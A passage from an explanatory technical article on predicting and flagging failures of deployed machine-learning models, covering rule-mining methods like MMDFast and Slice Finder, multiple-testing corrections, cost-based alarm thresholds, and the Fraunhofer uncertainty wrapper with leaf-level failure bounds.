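It then grows a decision tree with a depth of at most two on those features and reads a rule off each path. Of these rules it keeps the one with the highest *F-beta score*:

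*F*β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

In the formula, recall counts β times as much as precision. Setting β = 1 gives the F1 score, which treats the two equally. MMDFast uses β = 0.5 by default, which favours precision. At that setting, the rule "rain above 2 mm per hour and dark" scores 0.30, since its precision and recall are both 0.30. The broader rule "rain above 2 mm per hour" has a recall of 0.50 but a precision of only 0.10, so it scores 0.12.

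After choosing a rule, MMDFast removes the cases it covers and grows a new tree on the rest. All the rules in a single tree share its first split, but the new tree can start with a different one. Once MMDFast removes the 200 dark, rainy answers from the sign reader's log, a dirty lens gives a better first split than rain above 2 mm per hour, so a rule can test for a dirty lens alone.

By default, MMDFast keeps adding rules until they cover 60% of the failures, which can reduce precision. Suppose two of the failures with a dirty lens happened in dark, rainy conditions. "Rain above 2 mm per hour and dark, or lens dirty" then flags 494 answers, 103 of them failures, so precision is 21% and recall is 52%. If the third rule is "rain above 2 mm per hour", and five more of the failures with a dirty lens happened in rain by daylight, recall rises to 69% but precision falls to 11%. An operator who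 only wants reliable warnings would do better to stop after two rules.

### Accuracy on cases kept out of the search

Eberlein and colleagues compare the two methods on a model that predicts merge conflicts, which occur when software cannot automatically combine two developers' changes to the same code, using a log of about 50,000 cases from Python projects. MMD took about 37 minutes to find rules with a precision of 0.186 and a recall of 0.443. MMDFast took less than two seconds, and its rules, which use partly different features, had a precision of 0.344 and a recall of 0.617.

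Models for this task are about 95% accurate, so 10,000 predictions would include roughly 500 failures. At the reported rates, MMD would catch about 220 of them and raise 970 false alarms, while MMDFast would catch about 310 and raise 590. Both rule sets are much more precise than flagging cases at random, which would have a precision of 0.05, but most of their alarms are still false.

The researchers compared the methods on 11 data sets in total. These are the median results:

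| Task | MMD precision | MMD recall | MMD F1 | MMDFast precision | MMDFast recall | MMDFast F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts, Java | 0.195 | 0.373 | 0.246 | 0.300 | 0.694 | 0.424 |
| Merge conflicts, PHP | 0.136 | 0.627 | 0.226 | 0.326 | 0.664 | 0.438 |
| Merge conflicts, Python | 0.169 | 0.476 | 0.251 | 0.344 | 0.624 | 0.451 |
| Merge conflicts, Ruby | 0.144 | 0.614 | 0.233 | 0.349 | 0.625 | 0.456 |
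| Bug report closing time | 0.227 | 0.736 | 0.346 | 0.278 | 0.665 | 0.400 |
| Bank marketing | 0.355 | 0.685 | 0.459 | 0.385 | 0.643 | 0.486 |
| Spam email | 0.379 | 0.624 | 0.472 | 0.355 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Water quality | 0.388 | 0.849 | 0.498 | 0.403 | 0.821 | 0.522 |
| Job changes | 0.317 | 0.625 | 0.418 | 0.322 | 0.687 | 0.435 |
| Hotel bookings | 0.195 | 0.877 | 0.319 | 0.203 | 0.850 | 0.329 |
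| Heart failure | 0.465 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.652 | 0.588 |

MMDFast has a significantly higher F1 score on every task except heart failure, where the difference is not significant. But the large gains are all on the four merge conflict data sets, which have the same 28 features. On the other tasks, F1 rises by at most 0.054. The speedup is more general, ranging from 51 times on spam to 1,638 times on Ruby merge conflicts.

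The improvement in accuracy seems to come from the trees. When the researchers restricted MMD to the top three features but kept its beam search, it ran 1.5 to 9.8 times faster with no overall change in F1. Trees may improve accuracy because they can choose their own cut points, while MMD must use ones fixed in advance.

For these results, the researchers report building the rules on 80% of each data set and scoring them on the other 20%, repeating this 25 times with different splits. The deployed model in each test was a random forest, and the paper does not specify whether it had trained on the same 80%. If it had, the rules would have had few errors to learn from, because a random forest with default settings gets nearly all of its own training cases right. Buchwinkler avoided this problem by labelling failures only on cases the forest had not seen, but then seems to have scored the rules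 on the same cases used to build them. His finding that tree-based rule sets beat MMD's on 10 of 11 data sets therefore doesn't show how well the rules would do on new cases.

The F1 scores are also hard to interpret because Eberlein and colleagues do not list the base error rates with them. If a model fails on 35% of cases, flagging every case gives a precision of 0.35, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.52, the same as MMDFast's score for water quality. To detect this problem, Buchwinkler also measured *specificity*, the share of the model's correct answers that a rule doesn't flag. On the spam and water data, it was hard to get a single rule from either MMD or the tree method that didn't flag almost everything. The published hotel rule flags bookings made between about 8 and 228 days ahead. It may have a similar weakness, since it covers 85% of the failures with a precision of only 0.20.

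The heart failure rule has a different problem, because part of it relies on a value that a hospital would not know when the model made a prediction. The rule flags patients whose "time" (length of follow-up) is at most 132, who are older than 68 or who have high creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function. Buchwinkler removed "time" as too closely tied to the outcome, since only patients who survive need further visits. This part of the rule therefore could not warn of an error in advance.

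### Searching from large groups to small ones

MMD and MMDFast look for a set of rules that together cover enough failures. In *Slice Finder* (2019), Chung, Kraska and colleagues instead look for the largest groups, or "slices", in which a model does clearly worse than it does elsewhere. They measure this by the model's *loss*, a number that is higher for worse predictions. For a group *S* and all the other cases *S*′, the *effect size* is

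(mean loss in *S* − mean loss in *S*′) / √((σ²*S* + σ²*S*′) / 2)

where σ² is the variance of the loss. Dividing by the typical spread gives a difference that users can compare across models and types of loss.

Slice Finder starts with groups that satisfy a single condition. If a group's effect size is above a chosen threshold and the difference is statistically significant, Slice Finder reports the group and does not divide it further. Otherwise it adds a second condition, then a third, until it has found as many groups as the user wanted.

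If each failure in the sign reader's log has a loss of 1 and each success a loss of 0, the effect sizes are 0.13 for "dark", 0.40 for "rain above 2 mm per hour" and 0.50 for "lens dirty". With a threshold of 0.45, Slice Finder would report "lens dirty" first. It would then extend the other two conditions and find "rain above 2 mm per hour and dark", which has an effect size of 0.85. Starting with single conditions keeps the rules short and the groups large, but it can also leave a small group with an extreme failure rate unreported if that group lies inside a larger one that already qualifies.

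### False discoveries among thousands of candidates

A search that tests enough rules will find some that look good by chance. Suppose a model fails at random on 2% of cases, so that no rule can predict its failures. A search tests the 122,472 pairs of conditions from the earlier example, and each pair covers 100 logged cases. On average, a pair will cover two failures, but it has about a 1.5% chance of covering six or more. The search should find about 1,900 rules with at least three times the base error rate, including about four with at least five times the base rate. Many of these rules will overlap, but that does not change the expected numbers.

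A *multiple-testing correction* demands stronger evidence when there are more candidates. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false finding by the number of tests. To keep the overall chance at 5% or less, each rule covering 100 cases would need this many failures:

| Rules tested | Largest acceptable chance per rule | Failures needed in 100 cases |
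|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 6 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 8 |
| 122,472 | 0.0000004 | 13 |

The stricter standard also misses real weaknesses. A group with a true failure rate of 10%, five times the base rate, would produce 13 or more failures in 100 cases only about 20% of the time.

Other corrections allow a few false findings so that they miss fewer real ones. They limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported rules that are false. Slice Finder uses a version called alpha-investing, which suits a search that tests groups one at a time. It starts with a budget for false findings, uses some of it on each test and regains some whenever a test finds a significant result. Testing the most promising groups first therefore makes the budget last longer.

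Testing the rules on a fresh sample is often a better solution. An analyst can search one part of the log freely, choose 20 rules and test only those on cases not used in the search. Each rule then needs eight failures in 100 fresh cases to pass, instead of 13, and a group with a true failure rate of 10% would pass about 79% of the time. However, this leaves fewer cases for the search. If the analyst keeps revising the rules after seeing the test results, the fresh sample also becomes part of the search.

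Unlike a multiple-testing correction, a fresh sample also gives a fair estimate of each rule's failure rate, as held-out cases do for the leaves of a tree. Neither MMD nor MMDFast corrects for the number of candidates. Eberlein and colleagues test each rule set as a whole on held-out data, but not the separate rules within it.

### Conditions built from concepts in images

Barlow's image features are unnamed signals from a neural network, so a person has to work out what each one responds to. A *concept bottleneck model* is a neural network that avoids this step by first estimating whether named concepts are present in an image and then predicting the class from those estimates alone. For example, a model for skin lesions might estimate whether "asymmetry" and "dark skin" are present before predicting melanoma.

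Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, use these concepts to describe groups of errors. They take the images that the model misclassified in a held-out validation set and measure how much each concept influences the prediction. If *ĉ* is the estimated probability that a concept is present, its score is

(1 − *ĉ*) × *D*(*ŷ*₀, *ŷ*) + *ĉ* × *D*(*ŷ*₁, *ŷ*)

Here *ŷ* is the model's original set of class probabilities, *ŷ*₀ and *ŷ*₁ are its probabilities with the concept forced to "absent" and "present", and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For each true class, the method averages the scores over the misclassified images and keeps the highest-scoring concepts.

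It then clusters the misclassified images by the model's estimates for those concepts. The training objective favours clusters whose images share the same true and estimated concepts, so that each cluster represents one kind of mistake. To describe a cluster, the method again forces concepts on or off and picks the ones that most affect which cluster an image belongs to, giving a description such as "dark skin present, asymmetry absent". Finally, it ranks clusters higher if their images are similar and receive the same wrong label, and lower if they are very small.

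Konforti and colleagues report that CB-SLICE recovers known biases better than earlier methods across several benchmarks. Many of those methods use a separate language model to describe each group of errors, and the description may bear little relation to how the classifier made its predictions. CB-SLICE draws its descriptions from the classifier's own concepts. But it works only on concept bottleneck models, and it can miss errors in the final step, where the model may predict the wrong class from the right concepts.

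CB-SLICE also forms its clusters from misclassified images only, so its descriptions are not yet failure predictors. A cluster may be described by "dark skin present" even though the model classified thousands of other images with dark skin correctly. Before using the description as a warning, an operator would have to count the correctly classified images that also fit it and calculate its precision.

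### Failure patterns in words

For text, the conditions can be ordinary descriptions, such as "linear equations in one variable". *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) examines whether people can use such descriptions to decide when to rely on a language model. An earlier attempt to teach people GPT-3.5's weaknesses had not made them more accurate when they used the model to help answer exam questions. The researchers wanted to know whether this was because the model had no clear failure patterns, the method had described them badly, or the experiment had measured the wrong thing.

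They first grouped questions by labels that people had already assigned. For each group they calculated coverage (recall) and the *error ratio*, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. They counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, which means a precision of at least one third. In a set of 4,900 school maths problems labelled with 49 curriculum standards, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, containing 37.6% of its errors, and GPT-4o had one, containing 11.2%. These counts leave out a standard with 0% accuracy because its error ratio would have skewed the analysis, a problem that using precision would have avoided.

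So failure patterns did exist, at least for these older models. But in one set of exam questions, every maths subject crossed the threshold for GPT-3.5. Warning users about all of them would amount to advising against using the model for maths. That advice is useful, but it does not separate the model's wrong maths answers from its right ones.

The researchers then tested whether four automatic methods could rediscover the known patterns. Another language model rated how well each method's descriptions matched them, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The simplest method gave GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong and asked what they had in common. It averaged between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and the questions. The method from the earlier teaching experiment, which clusters questions by numerical representations of their meaning, never averaged above 3.25. Descriptions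 that scored 3 often left out something important. The ratings don't measure false discoveries, so a method could list every known pattern and a dozen false ones without lowering its score.

In the final experiment, 20 people decided whether they would use the model for each of 20 exam questions. They then studied descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at anticipating the model's failures, and the average improvement was large and statistically significant. This suggests the earlier experiment partly measured the wrong thing, because people who know a model is likely to be wrong may still be unable to answer the question themselves. But everyone studied the descriptions, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their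 friends, whom the researchers recruited after a pilot with online workers went badly.

Descriptions are harder to apply consistently than threshold rules, because a reader has to judge whether a question matches a description, while a computer can check whether rainfall is above 2 mm per hour the same way every time. People's accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% for questions about global facts and from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics, both of which the descriptions mentioned. It fell from 50% to 8% for machine learning and from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios, apparently because people applied descriptions that did not clearly fit.

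## Raising an alarm when failures are rare

Trees and rules sort cases into groups with different failure rates, but an operator still has to decide which rates are high enough for an alarm. That decision depends on how harmful a missed failure is compared with a false alarm, and on how accurately the operator can estimate the rates. Accurate estimates are difficult when failures are rare, because a leaf may contain few or none.

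### Setting the alarm threshold from costs

Suppose a false alarm costs c_false and a missed failure costs c_missed, while true alarms and unflagged correct answers cost nothing. If a case has failure probability *p*, flagging it costs (1 − *p*) × c_false on average, since the alarm is false whenever the answer is right. Not flagging it costs *p* × c_missed on average. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

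*p* > c_false / (c_false + c_missed)

This threshold comes from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). The sign reader's tree has leaves with failure rates of 30% (rainy and dark), 5% (rainy and light) and 1.1% (drier), so the threshold affects its alarms as follows:

| Cost of a missed failure, if a false alarm costs 1 | Alarm threshold | Leaves flagged | Precision | Recall | Alarms per 1,000 answers |
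|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | None | – | 0% | 0 |
| 9 | 10% | Rainy and dark | 30% | 30% | 20 |
| 30 | 3.2% | Both rainy leaves | 10% | 50% | 100 |
| 99 | 1% | All | 2% | 100% | 1,000 |

Adding up the errors gives the same answer. If a missed failure counts as much as 30 false alarms, flagging both rainy leaves gives 90 false alarms and 10 missed failures per 1,000 answers, for a total of 390. The total would be 434 for flagging only the dark, rainy leaf, 600 for flagging nothing and 980 for flagging everything.

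The operator doesn't need to know exactly how much worse a missed failure is than a false alarm. Flagging both rainy leaves is the best policy whenever a missed failure is between 19 and 89 times as bad.

The formula changes if true alarms also have a cost. When a person has to check every flagged answer, every alarm costs one check, and the threshold becomes the cost of a check divided by the cost of a missed failure. The two formulas are easy to mix up. An example in the documentation of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, sets the cost of a false alarm at 1, a missed case at 5 and a true alarm at 0. It gives the threshold as 1/5, which would be right if every alarm cost 1, but Elkan's formula gives 1/6 for these costs.

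The formula also assumes that an alarm always prevents the harm. If the person checking catches only 80% of the flagged failures, an alarm on a wrong answer saves an average of 24 instead of 30, and the threshold rises from 1/31 (about 3.2%) to 1/25 (4%).

### Giving failures more weight

A tree that predicts the majority outcome in each leaf has a threshold of 50%, so the sign reader's tree never predicts a failure. One remedy is to give failures more weight when growing the tree. If each failure counts as 30 cases, the 200 failures weigh as much as 6,000 successes, and failures outweigh successes in both rainy leaves. The majority vote then flags the same leaves as a threshold of 3.2%. In general, a majority vote with failures weighted by *w* is the same as a threshold of 1/(1 + *w*) on the unweighted rates, as long as the weights don't change the tree's splits.

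CART can achieve the same thing with *altered priors*. An outcome's prior is the share of cases assumed to have that outcome. Altering the priors means multiplying each one by the cost of misclassifying that outcome, then rescaling them to add up to 1. In the sign reader's log, failures have a share of 0.02 and a cost of 30, while successes have a share of 0.98 and a cost of 1. The altered prior for failure is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.98), or 38%, which is also the failures' share of the weighted log.

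This works with more than two outcomes, such as "correct", "harmless error" and "dangerous error". The R Project's test code for rpart, a version of CART, has an example with three outcomes whose shares are 20%, 30% and 50%. The penalties for mistaking each outcome for the others add up to 4, 8 and 2, so the altered priors are 4/21, 12/21 and 5/21.

The rpart manual, Therneau and Atkinson's *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines* (2019), describes a second way to include costs, a generalized Gini index that multiplies each kind of mistake by its cost. With only two outcomes, this doesn't change the choice of splits, because it multiplies every group's impurity by the same number, c_false + c_missed.

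Weights and altered priors can change the splits, because they favour groups that contain more of the failures. In the sign reader's log, the second-best first split without weights is rain above 5 mm per hour. When failures are weighted by 30, it is rain above 0.5 mm per hour, which covers nearly three times as many failures. The best split is rain above 2 mm per hour in both cases. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* argues that changing the balance of classes generally has little effect on the trees that standard methods produce. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* cites a 2003 experiment by Maloof in which duplicating cases from the rarer class, or removing some from the more common one, had almost exactly the same effect as moving the threshold.

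Weighting also makes the leaf probabilities wrong. With failures weighted by 30, the sign reader's leaves have failure probabilities of 93%, 61% and 25% instead of 30%, 5% and 1.1%. An operator who took the 93% literally would expect nearly all answers in dark, rainy conditions to be wrong, when 70% of them are right. Applying the 3.2% threshold to these probabilities would count the costs twice and flag every answer. If *q* is the weighted probability, the true rate is

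*p* = *q* / (*q* + *w*(1 − *q*))

For the worst leaf, this gives 0.928 / (0.928 + 30 × 0.072), or 30%. Duplicating failures or discarding successes before growing the tree distorts the probabilities in the same way. Instead of using the formula, one can grow the tree with whatever weights work best and then recount failures, without weights, on representative held-out cases.

### Why most alarms are false

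The sign reader fails once in 50 answers, but many dangerous failures are much rarer. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 answers, and a failure predictor flags 90% of the failures and 1% of the correct answers. In a million answers, the predictor would flag 90 of the 100 failures and 9,999 of the 999,900 correct answers. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms, or 0.9%, would point to actual failures.

The same predictor would look much better on a less reliable model:

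| Base error rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

AUROC is 0.945 in every row, so it would not show the difference. For half the alarms to be real at a base error rate of 1 in 10,000, the predictor could flag only about 0.009% of correct answers, instead of the original 1%.

The sepsis model at Grady Memorial Hospital, with only 0.4% of its flags correct, has the same problem when it predicts sepsis itself.

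Alarms with such low precision can still be worth having. At 111 false alarms per real one, they save money if a missed failure costs more than 111 times as much as a false alarm and people keep responding. Drivers who have taken control a hundred times for no reason may start ignoring the alarm, which would lower recall in practice. A mild automatic response, such as slowing the car slightly, may suit such alarms better than asking the driver to take over.

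### Upper bounds for leaves with few failures

Rare failures also make it hard to tell which leaves are safe. If a model fails once in 10,000 answers, a log of 100,000 answers contains only about ten failures, and many leaves may have none. Their observed failure rate is 0%, but their true rate could be higher. An *upper bound* is the highest failure rate still plausible given the data.

For a leaf with no failures, the bound is easy to calculate exactly. Suppose the leaf holds *n* held-out cases, known as calibration cases. If the cases are independent and the true failure rate is *u*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *u*)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as *u* rises. The 95% upper bound is the value of *u* at which it falls to 5%, since a higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. In general, if α is 1 minus the confidence level, then

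(1 − *u*)ⁿ = α, so *u* = 1 − α^(1/*n*)

With 200 cases, *u* is 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or 1.5%, at 95% confidence. At 99.9% confidence, it is 3.4%.

| Calibration cases, none of them failures | 95% upper bound | 99.9% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.69% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.07% |

If none of the *n* cases in a leaf failed, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence and about 7/*n* at 99.9%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a failure at 95% confidence, and about 69,000 at 99.9%.

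If the leaf has *k* failures, the bound is the value of *u* at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer failures equals α. One failure among 200 cases, rather than none, raises the 95% bound from 1.5% to 2.4% and the 99.9% bound from 3.4% to 4.5%.

A small leaf can therefore trigger alarms without containing any failures. With 200 clean cases, a leaf has a 99.9% upper bound of 3.4%, just above the sign reader's 3.2% threshold. It would need 211 clean cases for the bound to fall below the threshold. The cost formula is meant to use the best estimate of the failure rate, and an upper bound is deliberately pessimistic. Using the bound causes more false alarms, but it protects against leaves that looked safe by luck.

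Splitting a tree further leaves fewer cases per leaf, which raises the bounds. It also creates another form of the multiple-testing problem, because each new leaf adds a bound that could be wrong. A 99.9% bound is too low at most 0.1% of the time, but with 50 leaves the chance that at least one is too low can reach about 5%.

### The uncertainty wrapper

Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, combined a tree with leaf bounds in a failure predictor called the *uncertainty wrapper*, introduced in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019). The wrapper works with any deployed model and computes an upper bound on the probability that each answer is wrong.

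*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes how to build a decision tree that predicts whether a deployed model will fail. Engineers first choose *quality factors*, which are conditions that could make an input harder, such as rain or a dirty lens. They need a way to measure each factor while the model is running. For rain, this could be a rain sensor or a neural network that recognizes rain in the image. The CART algorithm then grows the tree using these factors as inputs.

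Next, the engineers pass fresh calibration data through the tree and calculate an upper bound for each leaf. When a new input arrives, the wrapper measures its quality factors, finds its leaf and reports that leaf's bound. A separate check estimates the chance that the input is outside the model's intended *scope*, for example because GPS shows that a car built for German roads is in France.

A tree can be grown on unrepresentative data as long as it is calibrated on representative data. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018) points out that the input defects that matter most may be scarce in a representative sample. Gerber and colleagues trained their tree on simulated street scenes in which all kinds of weather were equally common, then calibrated it on scenes with weather drawn from ten years of observations. Oversampling bad weather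 distorts the leaf rates, much as class weights do, but calibration replaces those rates.

### Traffic signs in bad weather

Groß, Kläs and colleagues tested the wrapper on a neural network that reads traffic signs (*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, 2023). They used 1,307 series of photographs, each taken as a car approached one sign, and added nine artificial defects, including rain, haze, motion blur and a steamed-up lens. They used German weather records and street locations to draw realistic combinations of defects for the calibration and test images. The tree had a maximum depth of 8, each leaf held at least 200 calibration cases, and the bounds had a confidence level of 99.9%.

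The network misread 7.9% of single images. A majority vote over the images seen so far of the same sign reduced the error rate to 5.6% on average, and to 3.7% by the tenth image. To predict when the vote would be wrong, Groß and colleagues gave the tree four more features, including the share of images that agreed with the current majority.

The new wrapper's lowest bound on the failure rate was 0.72%, and it applied to 65.9% of cases. The earlier wrapper, which judged each image separately without voting, had a lowest bound more than twice as high, and it covered about half as many cases. So although the network was wrong about 8% of the time on single images, the new wrapper could identify a large group of answers with a failure rate below 1%.

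Groß and colleagues also compared Brier scores, which measure the average squared difference between the predicted failure probability and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a success). Lower scores are better. The earlier wrapper scored 0.066. Majority voting reduced this to 0.050, and the extra features reduced it to 0.036. All of the improvement from the extra features came from two of them, the share of agreeing images and the total certainty behind the majority answer.

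A simpler way to combine several images is to multiply their failure probabilities. Two images that each have a 10% chance of failure then have a combined chance of 1%. This method badly underestimated the failure rate because errors on images of the same sign are not independent. For example, dirt that hides a sign in one photograph will usually hide it in the next.

Dependence also affects the leaf bounds, which assume independent cases. The calibration set had about 110,000 images, but they came from only 392 series, each repeated with 28 combinations of defects. At the extreme, if all images from a series failed or succeeded together, 392 series without a failure would give a 99.9% bound of 1.7%, well above 0.72%. The real dependence is weaker because the defects varied. The wrapper's estimates were also not too low overall on the test signs. But the true confidence in the 0.72% bound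 is probably below 99.9%.

All the images were within the intended scope, so Groß and colleagues left out the scope check.

### Blood cells from 100 donors

In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023), the deployed models were four small neural networks that identify types of white blood cell from *flow cytometry* data. In flow cytometry, a machine passes cells through lasers one by one and records how brightly certain markers glow. The dataset covered 100 healthy donors, with about 65,000 recorded events each. The researchers used 33 donors to grow the trees, 33 to calibrate them and 34 to test them. They set the confidence level at 99% and required at least 200 calibration cases per leaf for lymphocytes (a broad class of white blood cells) and 50 for the three subtypes.

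The reported variances imply that these networks had error rates between about 0.1% and 0.7%. For lymphocytes, predicting the overall error rate for every cell would give a Brier score of 0.0047. A basic wrapper that used only marker brightness scored 0.0031. The best version scored 0.0026; it also considered how many other cells in the sample had similar brightness, and it used separate trees for positive and negative answers. For natural killer cells, where the network made the most errors, the corresponding scores were 0.0066, 0.0051 and 0.0043.

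Doctors usually want to know what share of a patient's cells belong to each type, so Jöckel and colleagues turned the bounds for single cells into a range for the whole sample. Suppose the network labels 20,000 of 65,000 cells as lymphocytes, each with a failure bound of 1%, and the other 45,000 cells each have a bound of 0.5%. Up to 200 of the 20,000 may not be lymphocytes, and up to 225 of the rest may be missed lymphocytes. The range for lymphocytes is then 19,800 to 20,225 cells, or 30.5% to 31.1% of the sample.

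A wide range is a reason to check a sample, but it doesn't identify the problem. Jöckel and colleagues examined three samples in detail. In one, the network appeared to be right and the human labels wrong. In another, two types of cell overlapped so much that only a new sample or different markers could have separated them. In the third, the network was wrong, but the range was too narrow to include the true share of natural killer cells.

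Jöckel and colleagues suggest that dependence between cells from the same donor may explain the third sample. The 2.3 million events in the calibration set came from only 33 people. If some people's blood is unusually hard to classify and none of the 33 had such blood, the 99% upper bound on the share of people who have it would be 13%. Finding one such person among 34 test donors would therefore not be surprising. All the donors were healthy, so the bounds may not hold for patients with blood diseases.

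### Smoothing the jumps between leaves

A tree can give very different bounds to nearly identical inputs. If it splits on distance at 15 metres, pedestrians at 14.9 and 15.1 metres may get quite different failure probabilities. Gerber and colleagues tried five ways to smooth these jumps, using about two million simulated cases and the widely used object detector YOLOv3. They tested a random forest, a "fuzzy" tree, a "soft" tree, and forests of fuzzy trees and of soft trees. In fuzzy and soft trees, a case near a split follows both branches, with weights that depend on how close it is, and the final estimate is a weighted average of the leaves.

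| Method | Brier score | Part of the score due to estimates that were too low |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 0.122 | 0.0000007 |
| Random forest | 0.119 | 0.059 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.136 | 0.076 |
| Fuzzy forest | 0.138 | 0.086 |
| Soft tree | 0.162 | 0.107 |
| Soft forest | 0.163 | 0.108 |

All five methods gave smoother estimates, but only the random forest had a better Brier score than the single tree. Gerber and colleagues conclude from the last column that the smoother methods are overconfident.

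The last column probably exaggerates the problem. The standard calculation groups cases that have the same estimate and compares that estimate with the group's failure rate. A single tree has a limited number of leaves, so each group is large, but a soft tree gives almost every case its own estimate. A group of one case has a failure rate of either 0% or 100%, so every failure makes its estimate look too low. This would also explain why, by the same calculation, the soft tree separates failures from successes almost perfectly, which is hard to believe given its poor Brier score.

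Smoothing still has a drawback. A leaf's bound comes from counting failures among the calibration cases in that leaf, but a smoothed estimate is a weighted average of several leaves, so it has no single group of calibration cases to count.

A more recent method, from Smits (2026) in *Ternary Decision Trees with Locally-Adaptive Uncertainty Zones*, keeps the sharp cuts but puts a zone of uncertainty around each one. The tree flags cases inside the zone and blends the predictions of both branches. The ideal width of the zone, much like an alarm threshold, depends on how much worse an error is than a flag. Smits, of the AI company Avathon, tested five ways to estimate the width on 71 public data sets. All five made the tree significantly more accurate on the cases it did not flag.

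The gains can be small, however. On a mammography data set, one version flagged 10.8% of cases, and accuracy on the rest was 0.71 percentage points higher than on the full set. This suggests that accuracy on the flagged cases was only about 7 points lower than on the others. Smits tested trees that make the original prediction, not trees that predict another model's failures, so it is unclear how well the method would work in an uncertainty wrapper.

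### Inputs outside the intended scope

Leaf bounds apply only to inputs like those in the calibration data. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows how to allow for other inputs, using the example of a car that must recognize stop signs in Germany. The researchers want 99.99% confidence that the car misses a sign without warning at most 0.2% of the time. If every input is in scope and every label is correct, a test on 100,000 images of stop signs can include at most 148 misses to meet this requirement.

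Suppose 0.05% of inputs are out of scope, perhaps because the car is abroad or the signs have a new design. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the model fails on all of it. That uses up a quarter of the permitted 0.2%. A failure predictor can recover some of that allowance. If it catches 85 of about 200 failures in testing, the 99.99% lower bound on its recall is about 30%. A GPS check that catches nearly all foreign trips helps a little more.

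Incorrect labels have a larger effect. If 0.1% of labels are wrong, each one could hide a failure, so the researchers subtract the full 0.1% from the allowance.

| Steps included in the calculation | Highest failure rate allowed in testing, correct labels | Same, with 0.1% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Also 0.05% of inputs out of scope | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Also a failure predictor with at least 30% recall | 0.21% | 0.11% |
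| Also a GPS check | 0.25% | 0.15% |

These limits apply to the upper bound, so the observed rate must be even lower. If only testing is used and 0.1% of labels are wrong, the test can include at most 63 misses in 100,000 images.

The GPS check is unusual because engineers can estimate how often it works. More general detectors flag new inputs that differ from the test data. Kläs and colleagues recommend using these detectors but doubt that the calculation should include them, because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar inputs on which to measure their recall.

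Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) describes a score that measures how far a batch of images differs statistically from the training data and converts that distance into an expected loss of accuracy. The score clearly separated the image collections in two tests. In the first, ten batches of traffic signs scored between 0 and 0.11, and ten batches of house numbers scored between 0.88 and 1. In the second, everyday photographs scored between 0.01 and 0.15, and city street scenes between 0.43 and 0.47. But house numbers look very different from traffic signs, and the score needs a batch of images, so the first test does not show whether it could catch a single unfamiliar sign.

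Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, found that the wrapper gave more reliable failure probabilities for single answers than conformal prediction, which was not designed for that task. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* reports that the automotive firm IAV applied the wrapper to an existing component, but gives no results. The institute also describes *UncertAInty*, a 30-month project that is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 25223, an international technical specification on uncertainty in AI.

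### Failures that a bound does not cover

Kläs and colleagues list three assumptions behind any bound of this kind. The calibration cases must be new to the model, represent the conditions of use and have correct labels. The calculation also requires the cases to be independent, and those in the traffic-sign and blood-cell data were not. Conditions can also change after deployment, so that calibration data no longer represent them.

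Even when all the assumptions hold, a bound applies only to a leaf's average failure rate. If fresh calibration data matched the sign reader's log, with 100 failures among 9,000 answers given in drier conditions, the 99.9% bound for that leaf would be about 1.5%. But the leaf includes 270 answers given with a dirty lens, and 38 of those (14%) were failures, a rate nearly ten times the bound. The wrapper can separate these cases only if someone chose lens dirt as a quality factor and the calibration data included enough cases with a dirty lens.

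Some kinds of failure will be missing from the log. A kind that occurs once in 100,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never appearing among 10,000, in which case no tree could learn a rule for it. The leaf bounds still cover such failures, because they apply to the total failure rate from all causes. They don't cover failures that only become possible later. If the authorities redesign the stop sign next year, today's calibration cases can't be used to estimate how often the model will misread the new one.

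A bound on the failure rate doesn't limit how much harm the failures cause. The failures in a leaf with a bound of 1.5% might all be misread parking signs, or they might include missed stop signs. To calculate a separate bound for the most dangerous failures, engineers can define failure more narrowly, as Kläs and colleagues do by counting only missed stop signs. But a narrower definition leaves fewer failures in the log, which makes it harder to train a tree to predict them.

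## Testing whether the warnings hold on new data

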